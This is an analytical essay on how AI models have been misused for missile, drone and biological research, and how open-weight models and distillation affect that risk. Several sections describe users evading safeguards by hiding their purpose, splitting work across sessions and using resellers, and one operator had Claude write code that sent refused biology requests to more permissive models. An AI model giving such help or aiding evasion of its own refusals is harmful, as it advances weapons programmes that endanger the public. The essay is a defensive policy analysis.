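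Anthropic releases the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the other version, Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted life scientists and cybersecurity teams. By default, the company keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days to monitor them for safety.

Anthropic also exempts some customers from the classifiers on its other models. It said in 2025 that it checks whether the organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and protects its computers. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted only individual employees who can show a need at large organisations, rather than everyone there. US government staff with security clearances can use Claude without the classifiers on classified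 networks.

The Irish Times reports that Google DeepMind also vets users for access to advanced capabilities and monitors account activity, but gives no criteria for who qualifies.

Trusted access gives the strongest help to trained scientists, who could also do more harm with it than a novice if they wanted to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a company event in June that drug companies already have protocols for handling dangerous biological material, and that AI developers can "piggyback on those protocols". This is a sensible way to choose customers, since a scientist who already works with a dangerous virus has had some scrutiny. But an AI company that approves an institution knows little about what each employee intends. Anthropic considers misuse through a trusted account unlikely but not implausible, and expects to approve more users over time.

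### Why weapons engineering is harder to screen

A company can build a biology classifier from a list of the most dangerous known pathogens, since governments and scientists broadly agree on which those are. Few people outside certain laboratories need detailed help producing them, so the company can block a wide range of questions related to each one and still serve most of its users.

Guidance software has no equivalent list. A delivery drone has to estimate its position from noisy sensors, compare it with the planned route and adjust its motors to correct the error. Engineers call the mathematics of such corrections control theory, and a munition that steers itself towards a fixed point can use the same equations. The code doesn't need to mention the payload or what is at the destination, so a user who wants help with a weapon can leave both out and ask about wind, battery life or a faulty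 sensor.

A classifier that blocked the mathematics weapons share with civilian machines would also block people who build crop sprayers, warehouse robots and self-driving cars. Blocking only explicit mentions of weapons would catch only careless users. Reviewing the whole account could help, since questions about flight paths are more suspicious when the same user also asks about explosives, but a cautious user can keep the two off the same account. Vetting users is less practical than in biology because drone developers include hobbyists and small firms that no institution supervises.

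Published test results for classifiers provide little evidence of how well any company screens requests about drones or conventional explosives. Cunningham and colleagues measured protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic gives priority to biological agents that could start a pandemic.

### If someone steals the weights

Someone who stole the weights could run and fine-tune the model as freely as an open-weight one, bypassing all of the hosted service's safeguards. Anthropic also removes some dangerous material from its training data, but thinks a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo the effect by fine-tuning.

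Anthropic believes most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its better-protected models, but it explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. Mowshowitz points out that the company's security was still at the same level in its August report, though its models had become considerably more capable. OpenAI says it has isolated the development of GPT-6 Astra more strictly and encrypts saved copies of the model. Outsiders can't easily check either company's security, partly because publishing the details would help thieves.

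States are a serious exception, because some of them have a use for a stolen model. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state that stole a model might keep it secret, while an insider or a criminal group might sell or publish it. Anthropic thinks stolen weights are unlikely to become widely available, partly because it expects to notice and shut down the copies. But it might not be able to shut them down if they spread through a file-sharing network, as LLaMA's leaked weights did.

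## What happened when weapon makers used a closed model?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes eleven cases in which people used Claude for weapons work or for biology that could support it. Six concern conventional weapons and five concern biology. The company stopped the activity between December 2025 and August 2026, but in nearly all the cases Claude did useful work before anyone intervened. Anthropic could then read what the users had been doing and close their accounts, but it couldn't take back the code and documents they already had.

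Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they give little idea of how common such misuse is, and nobody knows how many cases the company missed. Publishing stories about catching missile builders also helps Anthropic promote its closed models. None of the eleven cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models.

### Missile guidance in northern Yemen

A group in northern Yemen used Claude for three weapons programmes. One was a guided rocket that had a cheap, phone-class flight computer and was meant to home in on its target in the last phase of flight. Another was a multi-stage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The third was a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which travels at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight.

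The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers. Claude adapted a free autopilot program to the flight computer, wrote and tuned the code that estimates a vehicle's position and steers it, and ran flight simulations. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research, and another to check the first one's work.

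Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The users hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions so that no single conversation revealed the whole project. At some point they fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed. Anthropic knows about it because the users came back within hours to ask Claude why.

Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation, banned its accounts and shared its findings with partners in government and industry. But the group had already built simulation tools that work offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software. The group can keep testing designs with these tools, though it will need another source for new guidance code.

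Anthropic doesn't name the users, but the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, control northern Yemen. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told AP it was "unreasonable and illogical" that they would rely on open sources to develop weapons. Trevor Ball, an analyst at Armament Research Services, thought the Houthis might be looking into hypersonic missiles but said they were far from able to build them. The Houthis already have Iranian anti-ship missiles that can correct their course in flight, and Ball thought they probably wanted to rely less on Iranian shipments.

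Anthropic saw only part of the programme and found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. It also could not tell how far the group would have got without Claude, using its own programmers or another model. The group was building real rockets and thought Claude was worth considerable effort to use, but it is unknown whether Claude brought them closer to a working rocket.

### Military projects in China and Russia

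In mid-May 2026 a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, began using Claude Code to build a swarm of drones that would crash into their targets and explode. The team designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. It trained the recognition software on footage of fighting in Ukraine, tested the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. A small onboard language model would decide whether a drone should attack, observe or return. That model could not have been Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic can load Claude onto a drone, so the finished weapon would not have depended on the company. The team claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

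A researcher in China used Claude to build software for planning attacks on an opponent's air defences. It had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. The software worked out what each radar could detect, how effective jamming would be and which sites to suppress first. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, among them air bases, missile batteries and a command bunker. Anthropic linked the account to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences. The user also ran another model on an internal network and connected the software to it.

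Another user in China was developing a weapon to intercept torpedoes, and much of Claude's help was with paperwork. Claude drafted a specification for the system that aims and times the weapon, and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. After each draft of the proposal, the user told Claude to play a hostile expert reviewer and used the criticism to improve the next version. Claude also wrote parts of the control software and compared the design with American systems described in public sources. Anthropic believes the user worked with a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to sell the weapon to the navy, and that Claude mainly helped by speeding up the work.

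The last two conventional cases involved no weapon design. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European goods with civilian and military uses, including German magnetic sensors. Claude wrote requests for quotes that disguised the buyer. It also wrote briefings in which the manager told his director plainly that the scheme evaded European trade controls. In China, an editor who led a team of three used Claude to compile intelligence briefings on foreign microwave weapons, which can disable swarms of drones. The editor also tried to identify the supplier of a key component.

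Anthropic found the procurement case especially hard to detect because each request looked like ordinary commerce. It has since launched classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. These might have caught more of the Yemeni group's requests, but they would do little to catch someone buying sensors.

### Biologists whose purpose Anthropic could not establish

The people in the five biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

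In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months, so that it would spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can also help vaccine makers, but the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, New York Times reporter Volz quotes Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, as saying the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

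Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The research group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that the two models provided mostly clerical help with analysing data and designing the study.

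A much stronger model, Opus 5, drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The classifiers did not block the application because its stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene that helps it evade immunity. Knowing which gene does this is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen the effect.

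The other two scientists worked on toxins. One used Claude to catalogue animal venoms and build software that optimises new variants, with painkillers and antidepressants among the goals. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The classifier hardly interfered with either project because Anthropic had built it around known weapons, and these scientists were designing new molecules that might turn out to be medicines.

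Some outside readers were surer of the scientists' motives than Anthropic was. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the findings before publication, told Volz they were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. In *Anthropic Park*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), a longtime critic of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, argues that the only reason to do the chikungunya work today is to threaten or cause harm. He found the bird flu project odd, though, because other scientists had published similar work in 2012 and 2013.

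Weber's description goes further than the published evidence. The military institute is a good reason for suspicion, but the scientists' hiding their location is a weaker one, since anyone in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to do that to use its models. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

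Anthropic concludes that it can offer its strongest biology abilities safely only through trusted access. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it already sells access this way, but the toxin cases support the conclusion, since the classifier could not determine what the new molecules were for.

### How the users got in, and how long they stayed

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or Russia. Users there connected through servers in other countries, and some of the biologists used resellers. The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller that had more than a dozen unrelated customers and passed on tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Anthropic at first saw all these customers as one account, which makes it harder to notice when one person keeps returning to the same subject.

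The chikungunya request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists at civilian and military institutions. Its operators used a zero data retention service, meaning the provider doesn't store customers' conversations. Businesses with confidential data have good reasons to want this, but it removes the history Anthropic would need to review an account. Anthropic could still block requests as they arrived, which is how it discovered the platform.

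Regional limits failed to keep these users out, but they gave Anthropic a simple reason to remove them. Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region, without deciding whether their science was legitimate. A scientist doing the same work in a country where Claude is available would have been harder to exclude.

Anthropic seldom states how long a project ran before the company noticed it. The Russian drone team had at most about three and a half months, since it started in mid-May and the period covered ended in August. The bird flu researcher had several weeks. No dates are public for the Yemeni group, but it had time to develop guidance software, fire a rocket and return with questions. Classifiers can stop a recognisable request within seconds, but an investigation into a disguised project may begin after much of the work is finished.

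Investigators could see a great deal once they looked. They connected nine accounts to the Russian drone team and found that eight were used only for ordinary freelance work, so a review of those eight alone would have found nothing wrong. They read the Moscow manager's messages to his director and saw the Chinese researcher switch the scenario to Taiwan. Governments, United Nations panels and private investigators usually have to reconstruct weapons programmes from public sources and recovered hardware, which rarely preserve a user's reasons or failed attempts.

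### What a ban leaves behind

For the weapons development cases, Anthropic defines "disrupted" as having banned every account it could link to a user, and says this shut down the whole operation. But the bans stopped only the operation's use of Claude, and sometimes only briefly. After Anthropic banned the platform behind the chikungunya request, the operator regained access within days. Within weeks he was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while his customers kept accessing Claude through companies that retained no data.

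The operator also changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. He wrote an automated test that failed if one of these requests reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this rerouting, because the operator presented it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit the written results. They described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain, which may have made the work look less dangerous. Anthropic says it is banning the new accounts as it finds them.

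Banning an account also doesn't affect finished work. Claude Code saved the drone team's software directly into the team's own files, and the torpedo developer can still submit the proposal. In a surveillance case from the same collection, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The system ran on local models on the customer's premises, so banning the consultant's account had no effect on it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

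Bans still disrupt users' work. The Yemeni group lost its programming help after a failed test, when it presumably had faults to fix. Each new account a banned user opens also gives the company another chance to notice the project. Anthropic also warned competitors when it found a user working on several platforms.

### Boko Haram's use of several AI services

Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge studied weapons work with AI by interviewing people who had taken part in it. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram for research published in July 2026, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich told France 24 that she had worked on the group for almost a decade and still needed to build a lot of trust before people would talk (*How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, 2026).

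Former members said that both major factions had set up special AI units. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that these units had five to 20 people each. Contacts linked to Islamic State supplied laptops, paid subscriptions and training, including a session for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed questions to the units or to commanders.

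The units asked for help with identifying and repairing captured weapons, planning attacks and reviewing what had gone wrong. They also asked about explosive devices, and former members said the answers made their bombs more powerful. One faction used AI to learn how to jump over defensive trenches on motorcycles, an idea it took from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

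The tools sometimes refused requests about weapons, but former members described this as manageable. Trained users gave an innocent pretext, asked their trainers for help or tried another tool. They switched accounts when a company blocked one or it became risky to use. The factions had already organised their work to exploit the weaknesses that Anthropic later found in its own controls.

The units used closed services such as ChatGPT and Claude, but also Meta AI and DeepSeek, whose developers published model weights. HSToday describes accounts and paid subscriptions, so the units probably used Meta AI and DeepSeek as hosted services too. Nothing in the published reports suggests that they ran a model on their own laptops. Their use of DeepSeek is therefore evidence about a service with weaker or different safeguards, and very little evidence about downloaded weights.

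AFP's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that most of this happened in 2023 and 2024, though one former member described use in 2025. The models were much weaker than today's, and their safeguards may have been too. AI companies say safety measures have improved considerably. ASIS is sceptical, citing tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57% of prompts based on real terrorism cases.

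Former members of an armed group may also misremember or exaggerate in interviews. Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that her interviews supported what his research had begun to find.

The largest gap in Anthropic's evidence is the users whom a host misses or fails to stop, and Juelich's study partly fills it. The companies behind these services held records of the units' requests and evidently blocked some of them, but the public learned how organised the effort was from defectors. Hosting gives a company a chance to notice a weapon maker, but someone still has to look, connect the accounts and act. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich said that strong safeguards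 at one provider don't make society safer if other providers don't care.

### If they had used a downloaded model

A terrorist who needs advice usually has to ask someone, who may be an informant. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, suggests that future AI systems could make plotters harder to detect by reducing their need to contact others. If a plotter uses a hosted model, the company at least receives the questions that would once have gone to an accomplice, but nobody receives them if the plotter uses a downloaded model.

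The table compares what came to light in six of the cases with what investigators might have found if the users had run a model privately.

| User | What came to light | What might still have come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Yemeni missile group | Three programmes, the guidance work and a failed test | A launch seen by satellite or radar, or recovered wreckage |
| Russian drone team | The design, its human targets and the team's other accounts | Wreckage, if the drones reached the battlefield |
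| Chinese air-defence researcher | Twelve versions of the software and the Taiwan targets | Little without a leak or an intelligence operation |
| Moscow procurement manager | The hidden buyer and an admission of sanctions evasion | Emails to suppliers, payments and customs records |
| Chikungunya researchers | The proposed experiments, the military institute and the platform | The application held by the funder, and any publications |
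| Boko Haram | AI units, foreign training and advice on explosives | Much the same, since the evidence came from former members |

The biggest loss would have been early knowledge of software. Buying parts, growing viruses and firing rockets all leave evidence outside a computer, but a program for planning air attacks may leave none until someone uses it. The Chinese researcher's case is a small example, because Anthropic discovered that he had a model on an internal network but has described only what he did with Claude.

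Losing the host's records would also leave fewer sources to check against one another. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each hold part of the evidence about terrorists' use of AI, with no safe way to combine it. When terrorists run a downloaded model themselves, the companies no longer have their part. Former members of a group can still talk, but usually years later, and no one may ever defect from a small team of freelancers.

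Open-weight models were free to download throughout the period of Anthropic's cases, yet these users disguised their locations and put up with refusals and bans to use Claude. They may have found Claude more capable, wanted a finished programming tool, or lacked the hardware to run a large model themselves. Using Claude kept their work where Anthropic could find it. Weapon makers could switch to open-weight models as those improve, and careful ones can learn from every published case that a host can read what they write.

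## How close are open-weight models to closed ones on weapons work?

On general tests, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. On weapons work, the gap depends heavily on the task. In simulated drone tests that Anthropic published in September 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came fairly close to the Claude models at dropping a payload on a stationary target, but was far worse than most of them at steering a drone into a car. In biology, open-weight models seem to know nearly as much as closed ones, and they refuse much less often.

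### Simulated drone tests

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes three tests of whether a model can write software that flies a small drone. The model gets a written brief and a simulated quadcopter with a camera. The simulation includes wind and imperfect sensors. The model writes flight code, launches the drone, receives the kind of data an engineer would collect from a test flight, then edits the code and tries again. It has 12 launches in each trial, or 15 in the payload test. Conditions vary slightly between launches so that the model can't memorise one scenario, but every model faces the same variations.

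In the first test, the drone starts in the air 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle and has 90 seconds to hit it. The test has nine settings, which differ in how the vehicle moves, how visible it is and what surrounds it. Each model made 60 launches per setting, and its score is the share that hit. Early launches count as much as late ones, which rewards a model for finding a working solution quickly. A weapon maker with unlimited simulated flights would care more about how well the final code worked.

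In the second test, the drone carries three dummy payloads. A flight succeeds if the median miss is five metres or less. In the third test, the model must fly the drone to a destination while its satellite navigation signal disappears or becomes false.

| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, high-visibility vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
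| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit the vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Payload within 5 m of a stationary target | Nearly all | 92% | Nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| Payload within 5 m of a slow-moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under half |
| Payload within 5 m of a camouflaged, zigzagging car | 44% | 53% | 30% | Almost none | Almost none |

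Kimi K3 is the only open-weight model in the table. Over 540 launches in the first test, it hit the vehicle about nine times, nearly always when the vehicle was parked and easy to see. Opus 5 hit it about 108 times, and Sonnet 5, a cheaper and weaker Claude model, hit it about four times, so K3's lead over Sonnet comes from a handful of launches. When the vehicle was a drab colour, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8% of launches, and no model could consistently hit one that was camouflaged or evading.

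K3 did much better with payloads, at least in the easier settings. It also flew competently with a clean navigation signal, which Sonnet 5 could not do reliably. But K3 kept relying on the signal after it became false or dropped out, and ended well over 100 metres from the destination in all four settings with interference. Opus 5 typically ended 15 to 20 metres away when the signal dropped out. Handling interference matters in a war such as Ukraine's, where both sides jam satellite navigation.

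All the tests ran in simulation, with simpler images than a real camera would record, but the models had no internet access or human help. Anthropic thinks a person with web access and real test flights could correct many of the weaker models' mistakes. If so, an engineer working with K3 might close part of the gap. Nobody knows how much any of these models would add to what a competent drone programmer can already do, because Anthropic didn't measure it.

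Anthropic concludes that open-weight models are close enough behind closed ones that no one should rely on the gap for safety. The payload results support this better than the strike results, where Opus 5 did more than ten times as well as K3. Anthropic designed the tests and sells the other four models, and it benefits commercially from both a lead over K3 and a warning about open weights. Still, a weapon maker doesn't need the best model. The people Anthropic caught working on missiles and drone swarms used models below its strongest class, and K3 already matches or beats Sonnet 5 on most of the test tasks.

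### Biology knowledge and refusals

Steph Guerra leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, where her team tested several open-weight models in 2026. In an interview with the institute, she described their capabilities as "quite comparable" to those of leading models and said that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. She gave no scores, so we can't tell from her description how many months, if any, the open-weight models lag behind. Her description fits the RAND study described earlier, in which open-weight and closed models did about equally well on plain questions about biological tools.

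Even if open-weight models match closed ones, both may still fall short of what an attacker needs. Guerra said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" by AI in biology. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's judgement two months earlier that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user, though Guerra and Anthropic may have had different thresholds in mind.

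The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. SaferAI estimated that the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, including biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cybersecurity test.

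In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model correctly answered 91.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions. Three leading closed models scored between 90.9% and 95.5%. On a harder set of olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the closed models scored 79% to 83%. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were right.

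GLM-5.2 is fairly typical in this respect. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous biology questions, while the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. An attacker may therefore not need to remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

These refusal rates affect how much the open-weight models' lag matters. CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards when it measured their abilities, to find the most they could do, but an unvetted member of the public gets the models with safeguards on. For someone who can't get trusted access or find a working jailbreak, an open-weight model that is a few months behind may already be the most useful source of dangerous biology advice.

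### Why the lag depends on the task

Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first scored as high as a new open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI has done this since at least 2025 and collects its results in *Open-weight models*. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months for the year so far, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The difference in score between open-weight and closed models was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

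The most recent figures come from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks how open-weight models score on a fixed version of another index. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, most major open-weight models arrived two to six months after a closed model with the same score. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier.

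If open-weight models have improved at biology as much as they have on this index, anyone could now download a model with the abilities that led Anthropic to block nearly all biology questions on Fable 5 in June. But SaferAI's biology tests covered the older GLM-5.2, and a general index is a poor guide to any particular skill.

Cybersecurity provides the best evidence of how lags differ, because government institutes have tested it repeatedly. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on short tasks that test a single skill. It was nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. That range of four to seven months was down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.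 In October 2026, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so the lag hasn't shrunk steadily.

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot AI published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity, so it provides no evidence about biology. K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so six and seven times. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser, K3 never gained full control of the target. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

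Long tasks widen the gap because small differences in reliability multiply. If one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 90%, the first will complete a task of 20 independent steps 36% of the time and the second only 12%. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where the model often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects more generally that open-weight models can look strong yet carry their skills over less well to unfamiliar problems. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an interest in that explanation.

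The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the benchmark. Developers can train for a public test deliberately, or by accident if its questions end up in their training data. On a public test of software repairs, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 89.6%. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the private test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the earlier Opus 4.6.

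Some skills also seem to spread more slowly than others. Epoch AI tested models on photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture and found open-weight models about seven months behind, nearly twice the general lag. Anthropic's September study found a similar difference between two geolocation tasks. K3's median error was 26 kilometres and the best Claude model's was 20 when they worked out where people lived from their social media posts, but the errors were 385 and 37 kilometres when they located photographs.

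AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cybersecurity tests, and nobody has published an estimate of how many months open-weight models lag in weapons engineering. The pattern still suggests that closed models probably have a larger lead on guidance projects than on explaining laboratory methods. A guidance project is a long programming task that may depend on interpreting camera images, and open-weight models are relatively weak at both. Explaining a laboratory method is a short task that relies on published knowledge.

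### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a computer that can run it well. The published files total about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. To answer at a useful speed, a computer must hold the weights in fast memory, and a good laptop has perhaps a fiftieth of the amount needed. One popular program for running models requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors for K3. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists a configuration with 64 or more, which would suit a service with many customers.

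People with less equipment have to use smaller models, which lag further behind the closed ones. In Mozilla's September figures, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index. The best one that fits on a single server was about ten points behind, and the best that fits on a single processor was about 23 points behind. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate these gaps.

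A state weapons programme or a well-funded company can buy or rent eight processors without much trouble. The Boko Haram units described earlier had laptops and paid subscriptions. They could not have run a model like K3 themselves with these, but they could have cheaply sent their questions to a company that hosts it. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack would cost, at the developers' advertised prices, about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But hardware limits then push poorer users back towards hosted services, which can read their requests.

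This barrier weakens every year. Mozilla estimates that the price of running a model about as good as GPT-4 has fallen from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) to about $0.40 in three years, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Developers also keep making small models more capable. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a gaming computer's graphics processor trailed the best closed models by a year or less. If that still holds, someone with a home computer can run an open-weight equivalent of a new closed model within a year, compared with around four months for someone with a data centre.

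### How distillation could shorten the lag

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many tasks, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights. The answers can include worked reasoning or judgements of which of several solutions is best, which teach the weaker model more than a bare result would. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

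Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was only about 670 exchanges per account, which helps explain why the activity was hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

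In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency extended the accusations to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the six companies had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that these distillation campaigns "form the core" of the companies' development strategy. Moonshot has denied distilling American models. Mozilla described the claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Fable 5 as "asserted, and unshown".

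Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips. It argues that their progress makes those restrictions look less effective than they are. Even if every exchange took place as alleged, their number doesn't establish how many months they saved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied answers.

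Anthropic alleges that Moonshot targeted Claude's skills in programming, tool use and computer vision. None of these is specific to weapons, but all could help with guidance software. If K3 learned them from Claude, its drone results suggest that it learned them incompletely. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 is so much worse than American models at exploiting software flaws. This is plausible because a developer can copy only the answers it receives, and closed services often refuse requests for advanced hacking.

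The same reasoning applies to biology. A closed model's refusals keep dangerous answers from the person asking and out of the training data of anyone distilling the model. Refusals could therefore make open-weight models lag further behind on dangerous skills, even while distillation helps them catch up on general ones. The benefit is limited because an open-weight developer can still train on published biology papers, and a model that reasons better will make better use of them. Restricting who can use a strong model also doesn't keep distillers out entirely. Anthropic acknowledges one distillation case involving its strongest models, Fable or Mythos.

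### What a few months of lag can buy

Suppose a company restricts a new closed model and an open-weight equivalent appears some months later. A simple estimate of the misuse the restriction averts is:

misuse averted = attempts per month × uplift × share stopped × months of lag.

Attempts is the number of people trying to use the closed model for a weapon. Uplift is how much the closed model would add to each person's chance of success, compared with the best open-weight model already available. The share stopped is the proportion of attempts in which the restriction prevents that help. All the numbers in the table are invented.

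| Case | Attempts per month | Uplift | Share stopped | Months of lag | Successes averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 2 points | 60% | 5 | 1.2 |
| Better classifiers | 20 | 2 points | 90% | 5 | 1.8 |
| Faster open-weight progress | 20 | 2 points | 60% | 2 | 0.48 |
| Attackers limited to home computers | 20 | 2 points | 60% | 12 | 2.88 |

In the starting case, with a five-month lag, the restriction averts 1.2 successful efforts (20 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 5). Better classifiers raise this by half. But if the lag fell to two months, even a restriction that stopped everyone would avert only 0.8. The restriction helps most against people who can't run a large model, because they wait longest for a substitute they can use privately.

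The formula overstates the benefit because it assumes the closed model keeps its full advantage for five months, when open-weight models actually catch up gradually. If the advantage shrank evenly from two percentage points to zero, the restriction would avert 0.6 successes in the starting case rather than 1.2. Some of the people it stopped would also try again once the open-weight model appeared. Delaying them is valuable if somebody uses the time. AISI describes the lag in cybersecurity as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. A company can fix a software flaw in that time, but a government would struggle to stockpile a new vaccine.

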